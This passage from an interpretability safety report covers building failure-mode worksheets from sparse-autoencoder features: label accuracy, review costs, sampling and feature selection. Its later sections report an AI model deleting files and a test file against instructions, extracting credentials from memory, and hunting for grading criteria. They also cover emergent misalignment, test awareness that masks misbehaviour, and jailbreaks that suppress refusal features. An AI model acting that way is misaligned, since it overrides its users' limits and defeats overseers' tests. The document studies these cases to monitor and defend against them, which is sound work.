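The macro-F1 scores were calculated against one author's labels for the 233 features that at least one expert had finished by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the same features separately, and the author consulted its reasons before choosing each final label. *DECODE* says that these labels aren't independent ground truth. The scores also depend heavily on a few features, because the two rarest categories contain only 27 of the 233 but determine two-fifths of the macro-F1.

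The classifier's labels were clearly much worse than the experts' own. They may be better on the rest of the dictionary, because the software selected many of the experts' cases, which make up the reference set, for their difficulty. Nobody checked a random sample of the other 16,151 features. The final totals come almost entirely from the classifiers, so "about half well explained" is an estimate with an unknown error. The three totals are similar, which is somewhat reassuring, but classifiers with the same design and inputs could make the same mistake.

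Pooling the three experts' results raised the macro-F1 to 0.62. The pooled result used manual labels wherever they existed, and every feature in the reference set had one, so this score measures the quality of the manual labels. It doesn't show whether pooling fixes the classifiers' mistakes in the rest of the dictionary. Replacing the classifiers' labels with manual ones produced most of the improvement, a net gain of 158 correct labels over the three sessions. Voting on the 33 features that more than one expert had labelled by hand added a net gain of nine.

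Human review is worth paying for mainly as a way to find labels with no pattern behind them, though it will also reject some good ones. A rule that used only similarity and automatic scores reached a macro-F1 of 0.36, not far below the 0.37 to 0.41 of each expert's full session, but it made different mistakes. It correctly classified only 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts correctly classified 67% to 87% of them in their sessions. The experts did worse on the well-explained features, correctly classifying 55% to 75%, compared with 84% for the rule.

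Cohen's kappa between the experts was 0.48 to 0.66, which is moderate to substantial agreement. They differed mainly in how strictly they judged whether a feature was well explained. Voting can't settle how strict to be, so a team should agree on a standard in advance and keep worked examples of borderline cases. *DECODE* recommends a shared codebook for this and suggests sending only uncertain features to additional experts.

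### Limiting the influence of the machine's label

The machine's label can influence what a reviewer looks for in the examples. *DECODE* groups similar phrases from the three explainers' labels, and the second expert read these groups before the examples. For feature 10361, the main phrase was "missing". The expert searched the examples for this pattern, found few matches and rejected the labels. In the next stage, the expert looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to well explained.

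The same expert reversed two more decisions in this way, and *DECODE* attributes all three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The other two experts formed their own idea from the examples first and didn't show the effect. Three features and one person are thin evidence, but for feature 10361, reading a correct label first led to a wrong rejection. Anchoring is better known for making people accept bad suggestions, which would be worse for a worksheet because nobody would look at the row again.

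The remedy in *DECODE* is to enforce an order in which the evidence comes before the labels. For an FMEA, the review of a row could run like this:

1. The reviewer sees active examples from the whole range of strengths, with some similar passages on which the feature is inactive, but no label.
2. The reviewer writes a short description of the pattern, or "no pattern".
3. The software reveals the machine's label, and the reviewer marks it as matching, too broad, too narrow or wrong.
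4. The reviewer sees the scores last, and returns to the examples if the scores disagree with the verdict.
5. The worksheet keeps both descriptions and any change of mind.

It would help to let reviewers test the feature on their own sentences, as one of the experts asked. The same expert found patterns in the form of words easier to miss than patterns of meaning, so the software should highlight repeated word fragments.

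A team can also measure anchoring directly by giving, say, 5% of the rows a label from another feature with a related subject, without telling reviewers which rows. If reviewers accept 15 of 100 false labels, they are probably accepting some of the machine's real mistakes too. The team would then need to restore the original labels.

This procedure takes longer than quickly accepting a label. Nobody has timed it, but two minutes per feature seems a reasonable allowance, based on the roughly eight hours it took to build the reference set of 233 features for *DECODE*.

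### The cost of reading every row

For N rows, r reviewers per row and t minutes per reading, the time in hours is:

H = N · r · t / 60

At the $70 an hour that the experts in *DECODE* received, the budget is:

| Rows | One reviewer, one minute | One reviewer, two minutes | Two reviewers, two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 273 hours, $19,100 | 546 hours, $38,200 | 1,092 hours, $76,500 |
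| 1 million | 16,667 hours, $1.17 million | 33,333 hours, $2.33 million | 66,667 hours, $4.67 million |
| 34 million | 567,000 hours, $40 million | 1.13 million hours, $79 million | 2.27 million hours, $159 million |

A small team could read the smallest dictionary in a few weeks. The largest, which is the size of Anthropic's biggest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, would take about 350 people a year at 1,600 hours each, even at one minute per row. These figures also assume that reviewers keep up their pace. Each expert in *DECODE* labelled for only about two hours, so its results don't show how fast or accurate reviewers would be after a month of the same work.

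Reviewers who read rows one at a time also miss some errors. In *DECODE*, one expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, and the expert noticed the arbitrary division only when seeing the two features together. The experts spent 28 to 49 minutes comparing 59 to 79 such pairs, so a full review needs extra time for comparisons.

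### The time that severity takes

These hours cover only checking the function column. To estimate how much time failure modes and ratings would add, a team can look at ordinary FMEAs that recorded staff time.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes how a team of seven analysed a lung radiotherapy service at a UK hospital. It also cites a much larger analysis of radiosurgery. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) follows teams of three to six people through eight processes in a Finnish hospital's department for children and adolescents. The person-hours in the table for the Finnish teams are based on the assumption that every member attended for the whole time.

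| Analysis | Failure modes | Person-hours | Minutes per failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiosurgery | 409 | 258 | 38 |
| Lung radiotherapy | 36 | 29.5 | 49 |
| Eight processes in Finland | 59 | 100.5 | 102 |

The teams therefore spent between 38 and 102 minutes of staff time per failure mode, or $44 to $119 at $70 an hour. Besides rating severity, they used that time to describe the process, discuss causes and controls, and, in Finland, plan corrective actions.

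Some of this time is hard to avoid. At the UK hospital, one person drafted 34 failure modes and each team member rated them alone, which took about an hour and a half. For half of them, the ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale, and the team needed a two-hour meeting to agree. A clinic described in *Failure mode and effects analysis* tried to divide the whole job into individual assignments, but the staff lacked the time and confidence to finish them, so it switched to weekly sessions with a facilitator.

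An hourly rate also doesn't capture whether people have time to do the work. The Finnish department proposed 19 topics and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 failed because the participants had no time.

The hypothetical screen flagged 20,930 of a million features as possibly severe. Covering one failure mode per feature would take 13,200 to 35,700 hours and cost $0.9 million to $2.5 million, which is far too much for most teams, and some features would need two or three failure modes. A worksheet of 500 failure modes would take 315 to 850 hours and cost $22,000 to $60,000. Feature rows could take longer than the hospital examples because nobody has worked with the features before. They could also go faster once a team can reuse loss statements it has already written.

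### Checking a sample

If reading everything is too expensive, a team can read a random sample and accept the whole list only if the sample is good enough. Factories call this acceptance sampling. If a share p of all labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n rows contains no wrong label is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n rows, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n for large n. With 300 rows and no errors, a team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At two minutes per row and $70 an hour, this check takes ten hours and costs $700.

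The necessary sample is nearly the same size for any large dictionary, but the same error rate produces more wrong rows in a larger one. An error rate of 1% means 164 wrong rows in a dictionary of 16,384 features, 10,000 in a dictionary of a million and 340,000 in a dictionary of 34 million.

A freshly labelled dictionary is very unlikely to pass acceptance sampling. If about half of the labels correspond to no pattern, as the totals in *DECODE* suggest, a sample of 300 would contain around 150 errors. The sample would still be useful for estimating the error rate to within about six percentage points. Acceptance sampling makes more sense after the team has removed the rows with poor scores.

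Requiring a perfect sample can also reject a good list. If only 0.1% of the labels were wrong, a list would still fail about one time in four. The alternative is to read more rows and allow a few errors, with the same 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%:

| Errors allowed in the sample | Rows to read | Chance that a list with 0.1% errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
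| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The team has to choose its row in this table before anyone starts reading. If it finds one error in 299 rows and then decides to read another 174, it gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every wrong label. If they notice only 70%, a clean sample of 300 rows limits the true error rate to about 1.4% instead of 1%. The false labels planted to measure anchoring can also be used to estimate the share they notice.

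Sampling can also save time within a row. A reviewer judging whether a label is too broad needs passages where the feature is inactive, but hardly any passages in a uniform sample contain the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests showing more strongly active passages and correcting for the uneven sample. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) develops this idea for crowd workers. Choosing the most informative inputs cut the cost by a factor of about 30 compared with uniform sampling, and a statistical method for combining several people's ratings cut the number of ratings by a further factor of about five. The tests used vision models, where a rater can judge an image at a glance, so the savings may be smaller for text.

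### Separate samples for severe rows

A random sample with no wrong labels gives almost no assurance about severe failures. If all 1,000 severe features in the earlier example of a million had wrong labels and every other label were correct, the error rate would be 0.1%, well within the 1% limit. A random sample of 300 would contain none of the wrong labels 74% of the time, and the team would then accept a worksheet in which every severe row was wrong.

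Reviewing 1,000 rows at two minutes each takes 33 hours and costs about $2,300, so the team could read every severe row if it knew which ones they were. Since it doesn't, it has to divide the dictionary using the best evidence available, such as the results of a screen, and review each part at a different rate. For example, it might read every flagged row and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones.

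The results from the parts need weights before anyone combines them. If a share w of all rows belongs to the flagged part, the error rate for the whole dictionary is:

p = w · p_flagged + (1 − w) · p_unflagged

Suppose that reviewers find errors in 10% of the 20,930 flagged rows and 2% of the 3,000 unflagged rows they read. The error rate across all the rows they read is 9%. Weighting the flagged rate by w = 0.021 and the unflagged rate by 1 − w gives about 2.2%. The report should show the two separate rates alongside the weighted one, since the flagged rows are more likely to be severe.

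Looking for severe features that the screen missed is much more expensive. If reviewers read a sample of 3,000 unflagged rows and find no severe features, there could still be nearly 1,000 among all the unflagged rows. To be 95% confident that there are fewer than 100, they would need to read about 28,900 rows and find none. At two minutes per row, this would take 963 hours and cost $67,000, and two minutes is probably too short to recognise a severe failure from a few examples. It may be better to spend the money on improving the screen or adding a second one that uses different evidence.

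### A budget for a million features

These figures are enough for a rough budget, with machine work priced at the 2024 rate for Llama 70B and human review at $70 an hour. The budget uses the hypothetical screen that flags 20,930 features.

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A label for every feature, at 4,100 tokens each | – | $1,400 |
| Detection and fuzzing once for every feature | – | $12,600 |
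| A screen that reads as much text as the explainer | – | $1,400 |
| Repeated scoring of the flagged features | – | $2,100 |
| One reviewer for every flagged feature | 698 | $48,800 |
| One reviewer for 3,000 unflagged features | 100 | $7,000 |
| A second reviewer for one in five of these rows | 160 | $11,200 |
| Team discussion of 500 failure modes | 315–850 | $22,000–$60,000 |
| Total | 1,270–1,810 | $107,000–$144,000 |

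This is roughly a tenth of the cost of having one person spend a minute on every row. The budget leaves out interventions, planted labels, reviewer training and the time to choose the 500 failure modes. Using a commercial model at the rate Andrylie and colleagues paid would raise the cost of labels and single scores for the full million from $14,000 to about $93,000, almost as much as the human review.

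Reading flagged rows is the largest fixed item, and it depends directly on the screen's false alarms. If the screen's specificity were 99% instead of 98%, it would flag about 10,900 features. This would save 333 hours of first review, or $23,300, which is more than the whole machine budget.

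## Selecting and grouping features into a worksheet people can review

A team that can review 500 rows has to leave nearly all of a million-feature dictionary off its worksheet. It can choose features by their labels, by the text that activates them, by how much they changed during training, or by how they affect the model's replies. It can also merge related features into one row. Researchers and developers have used all of these methods, often in combination, and each leaves out a different kind of feature.

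### Searching the labels

The easiest method is to search the labels for words such as "deception" or "weapon". Anthropic describes a similar method in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's tests that it published with the model. To study why an early version of the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers chose features whose labels seemed relevant, then measured the features' effects.

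One feature was labelled "unsafe and risky code". In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from another program's memory. When the researchers moderately amplified the feature, the model more often refused the task as unsafe, though an analyst reading the label might expect more attempts to extract the credentials. When they suppressed it, the model didn't consider searching the memory and worked by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification led to refusals. The label helped identify a relevant feature, but an effect entry based on only one strength could have given the wrong direction for the effect.

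A label search can't find a concept that has no feature. In another session, the model deleted a test file although its instructions said not to modify the tests. A separate tool translates activations into sentences, and its output mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader, and suspects the dictionary was too small. The tool's output can include false details, so this isn't certain. A search also misses relevant features with harmless labels, such as the ones for health-conscious drinks and music artists.

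### Comparing activity on test texts

Activity-based selection compares how active a feature is on two sets of text. Shi and colleagues, who cut 16,384 features to 32, ranked them by the size of this score:

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the feature's total activity on preferred replies, hᵢ⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features. C prevents a few stray activations from producing an extreme score, but it also lowers the ranking of rare features. A feature with 1% of the average activity would score about 0.01 even if it were active only on preferred replies. The top-ranked feature scored 0.59.

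Assogba and colleagues used a more formal rule to find features involved in jailbreaks. They compared each feature on the same words of a harmful request, with and without the jailbreak text around them. They dropped features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflected the jailbreak template. They then tested whether each remaining feature's typical change differed from zero, and corrected the results for the number of tests. Without a correction, testing 65,000 features with no real change at the 5% significance level would select about 3,250 of them.

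Their ranking divides the median change by its spread. A feature that responds to only one of the five attack types in the training data would change in about a fifth of the pairs, so its median change would be zero and it would rank at the bottom. The ranking is good at finding features that many attacks share, but an FMEA also needs features that matter for a single attack.

### Comparing two versions of a model

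Developers often want to know what a round of training changed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why OpenAI's GPT-4o became malicious on unrelated subjects after training on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, and they reduced it to ten:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the training, and kept 1,000 features based on how much their activity had risen.
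2. They forced on each of the 1,000 in the original model and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned replies, while limiting incoherent replies to 10%.
3. They confirmed that suppressing these features reduced misalignment in the retrained models.
4. They read the text that activated each of the ten most strongly, with the help of machine-written labels.

People examined only ten of about 2.1 million features, and each of the ten already had a measured effect. One of them, which responds to a "toxic persona", was especially effective at controlling the misalignment.

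The method needs a known behaviour and prompts that bring it out. It ranks features by how much their activity rose, so it would miss a protective feature that training had weakened. The causal test keeps only features that increase the behaviour when amplified, so it would have excluded Anthropic's "unsafe and risky code" feature, even though that feature clearly affected the credential search.

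Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a less targeted comparison from 2025, which the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The researchers trained a dictionary on one snapshot of the model and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final version. For each of six sets of prompts, the card lists the ten features whose average activity rose most.

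Most of these 60 entries have machine-written labels, but people had replaced the labels in 13 entries, which belong to five features. Many of the machine-written labels describe formatting, such as colons in data files or the start of a user's message, and would be useless as FMEA rows. But "Fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the tests for misbehaviour, and "Machine-generated text" did on another. These rankings suggested that the model had become more inclined to treat the tests as artificial.

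The researchers then tested whether these features affected behaviour. The model took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it. Suppressing features and other directions related to test awareness, one at a time, raised the rate of misaligned actions to at most 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features at the same strength left it at zero. Given the comparison with random features, an analyst could enter the result in the worksheet's effect column.

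The comparison found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, though Anthropic calls the experiments "far from airtight". One reason for caution is that the ranking averages each feature's activation over all tokens. A feature active on five tokens of a 5,000-token transcript has an average of 0.1% of its strength on those tokens, so it could easily miss the top ten.

Another approach is to train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both versions and look for features that belong to only one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the training objective can create such features. In one experiment, one way of penalising feature size encouraged exclusive features and another produced none. The exclusive features were about ten times as active as shared ones, and many were polysemantic. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoder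 objectives aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes from narrow training.

### Measuring the effect of each feature

A measured effect on the model's replies is a better reason for including a feature than its label or activity. But testing 5.9 million features on ten prompts each would take 59 million replies. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, therefore filtered the features by activity first. They used about 86,000 prompts per model and looked for features that help a model refuse harmful requests. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the numbers were:

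| Features that passed each step | Number left |
|---|---|
| The whole set of dictionaries, one per layer | About 5.9 million |
| Active on at least one prompt | 35,831 |
| Active on enough of the refused prompts | 3,015 |
| More total activity on refused prompts than on harmless ones | 1,670 |
| Ratio between the two above a set minimum | 1,080 |
| Largest difference relative to its variation (Cohen's *d*) | 50 |
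| Switching the feature off turned at least one refusal into compliance | 42 |

The filtering took less than a minute because it used activations that the software had already recorded. In the five models studied, 78% to 100% of the 50 candidates passed the last step, which required only one changed refusal. Some effects were very large. Switching off a single feature in Gemma 3 4B reversed 82.5% of the refusals in its test.

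Only 50 features reached the causal test, so the final number depends almost entirely on the earlier filters. Features described as "selected by causal effect" have therefore usually been selected by activity first and then checked for effects.

### Grouping features into families

Even a short list can contain many features for the same behaviour. Assogba and colleagues found that an effective defence against jailbreaks often needed tens to hundreds of features. One row for the group would be easier to review than a hundred rows that each describe a small part of the behaviour.

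The ten features that Anthropic linked to test awareness, four found by comparing snapshots and six by other searches, are an example of a family. Their labels include "Fantasy / fiction", "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God", and they could reasonably share the function "active when the situation seems unreal". But the researchers also suppressed these features and four related directions one at a time, which increased misaligned actions in some cases and had no effect in others. A row for the family can therefore have one function entry, but it should list a separate effect for each member and the effect of suppressing them together.

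A team can also reduce the number of activations to interpret by training the dictionary on longer units of text. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged the activations over each conversation turn before training an autoencoder on them. If 50 features are active per input, a 1,000-token reply produces 50,000 activations when each token is a separate input, but only 50 when the averaged reply is a single input.

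In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The most active features in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature in the averaged dictionary identified an incorrect answer to a number puzzle. A judge model preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time from these features, compared with 95% from ordinary ones. Der and colleagues present these as early results. For a worksheet, averaged features may be better for identifying a broad failure, and ordinary features for showing where in the reply it occurs.

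### What selection gives up

One of the main reasons for doing an FMEA is that analysts go through every part, including those nobody suspected. Selecting features weakens this benefit. If a rule picks 500 features out of a million, leaving out the other 999,500 doesn't show that they are safe, which a reader could easily forget when the worksheet looks complete.

Swain and Dutta's results show how selecting features by activity can miss important ones. A feature can be inactive because nothing in the text would activate it, or because other active features prevent the text from activating it, which they call suppression. On a jailbreak prompt, a suppressed refusal feature may look just like a feature unrelated to the request.

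Refused requests were rewritten as successful jailbreaks that still asked for the same thing, for instance by presenting them as fiction. In Qwen3-8B, the strength of one refusal feature fell from 44.1 to 19.9, and the suppression acting on it rose to 3.3 times its earlier level. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the strength of another feature fell from 59.6 to 11.9, and its suppression quadrupled. An analyst who looked only for features that become more active during jailbreaks would have left both off the worksheet.

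To test whether suppression could cause the change, Swain and Dutta kept the prompt the same and amplified the features that suppressed a refusal feature. Amplifying them to eight times their normal strength reduced the refusal feature's activity by 42% on average and turned 29% of refusals into compliance. Amplifying random active features from the same layers changed only 5% of refusals.

They rank features by a score called Counterfactual Activation Potential:

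CAP = z_α · z_γ · SC

Here z_α measures how strongly refused prompts push the feature towards being active, and z_γ measures how strongly other features suppress it. Both are relative to the average for the features that passed the causal test. SC is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the feature is switched off. If a feature is far below average on both z_α and z_γ, the two negative numbers multiply to a positive one and the feature can still rank high, so a team that uses the score should check the signs of both.

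The search also misses any feature that is suppressed on every prompt in the test, because it starts with features that are active on at least one prompt. It prefers those that are more active on refused prompts, so it can find a feature that works normally but stops activating during a jailbreak. More than 99% of the features in Qwen3-8B's dictionaries were not active on any of the prompts, so the search never considered them.

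### Testing a selection rule

A team can answer this objection by writing down its selection rule, defending it and testing it. Reviewing every feature wouldn't give complete coverage either, because no dictionary contains every concept in the model. If the worksheet includes the rule and lists the excluded features as a group, with the reason for excluding them, readers can at least see what nobody has examined.

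Some studies have tested their selected features. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of 100 features with high contrast scores and 100 random ones, and the selected features rated much higher. Assogba and colleagues chose features using five types of jailbreak and tested the resulting defence on seven others, where it beat similar methods that don't use a dictionary. Swain and Dutta repeated their whole search on a second set of harmful prompts and found largely the same features.

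These tests show that the selected features are relevant, but not how many relevant ones the rule rejected. To estimate that number, a team can run its causal test on a random sample of the rejects. In Qwen3-8B, the rule selected 50 features and rejected 35,781 active ones. If a team switched off 300 of the rejects at random and found no effect on refusals, there could still be about 350 important features among the rest. The team also can't use this test on silent features, because switching them off changes nothing.

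### Starting from the hazards

A team can avoid some of these problems by first listing the ways the whole system could do harm, then looking for features relevant to each one. The worksheet's rows then come from this list instead of from the feature labels, which serve as evidence about each hazard.

The closest documented case is Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview during training. The researchers began with a list of concerns, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Software generated pairs of texts with and without each concept and used them to find matching features. It then flagged any training transcript where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.

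A language model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model under study reading about deception or writing fiction. People read the most concerning groups. In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model under study searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on.

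Using the highest activation instead of the average can catch a brief event, but it also produces many false alarms. If a team monitored 100 independent features, each with a threshold that 1% of ordinary transcripts exceed, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The sorting step is therefore essential, and someone should check a sample of the transcripts it removes.

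For the company that writes profiles of people, the hazard-first row would begin with "the profile makes an unsupported claim about someone's reputation". Feature 157 would appear in an evidence column, with its label and the result of switching it off. If the feature had no effect, the company would delete that evidence but keep the row, because the hazard would still exist. In a feature-first worksheet, the company might delete the whole row.

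Like any functional analysis, this order misses hazards that nobody has thought of. Anthropic partly addressed this by adding features its researchers noticed while reading individual transcripts. A team can sensibly build the main worksheet from hazards and use the feature-based methods to search for new ones. The "Fake or suspicious content" feature was valuable in that search because it led the researchers to investigate how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test.

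### Updating the worksheet

A worksheet needs revision whenever the developer trains the model further, replaces the dictionary or moves to a new model. Different parts survive each change:

| Part of the worksheet | Same model after more training | New dictionary for the same model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards and severity of end effects | Keep if the use is the same | Keep | Keep if the use is the same, and look for new abilities |
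| Selection rule and test texts | Keep and run again | Keep and run again | Keep and run again |
| Feature numbers and labels | Keep if the old dictionary still works, and rescore a sample | Match old features to new ones, and check each label | Write again, with the old labels as suggestions |
| Measured effects | Measure again | Measure again for each matched feature | Measure again |

Anthropic reused one dictionary across snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after checking that its reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable. Reusing a dictionary keeps the worksheet rows comparable, but the old dictionary may have no feature for something the model learned later. A feature's effects are less likely to carry over between snapshots. When the researchers suppressed the same directions in an earlier snapshot, misaligned actions increased much more than in the final model.

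Feature numbers in a new dictionary are arbitrary, so the team has to match its features to the old ones by direction. *Med-SegLens* (2026) matches features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The method counts a pair as shared only if its similarity is above 0.8, a threshold chosen by trying several values. That work used medical images, so a language-model team would need to find its own threshold. Directions in two separately trained models aren't directly comparable, so the team would have to match features across those models by their activity on the same text.

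It may be easier to start the new dictionary from the old one and track which features change, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) does when a language model learns to process images. A feature can change because the training text changed or because the model did. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, tried to separate these causes by changing the text first in one run and the model first in another. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) instead describes each new model using a fixed reference set of features and reports whatever doesn't fit as a remainder, which would belong on an FMEA's list of excluded items.

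### An acceptance checklist

An assessor can test a finished worksheet without repeating all the work. The assessor first checks that the worksheet describes the model version being assessed, because the remaining results mean little if it doesn't.

| What the assessor needs to establish | Test |
|---|---|
| The worksheet describes the deployed model | Run the dictionary on that model and compare the reconstruction error and number of active features with the recorded values |
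| The selection rule is reproducible | Have someone outside the team apply the written rule, then repeat it on a second set of test texts |
| The rule didn't reject many important features | Run the causal test on a random sample of excluded features and report the upper limit on what it missed |
| The rule can find suppressed features | Compare refused requests with jailbreak versions, and check that the worksheet covers features that went quiet |
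| The labels are accurate | Have reviewers describe a random sample of rows from active and similar inactive passages before they see the labels |
| The effects are real | Repeat a sample of interventions in both directions and at several strengths, with random features for comparison |
| Each family belongs together | Switch off its members separately and then as a group |
| Known hazards are covered | Take incidents that the team didn't use for selection, and look for a row or a stated exclusion for each |
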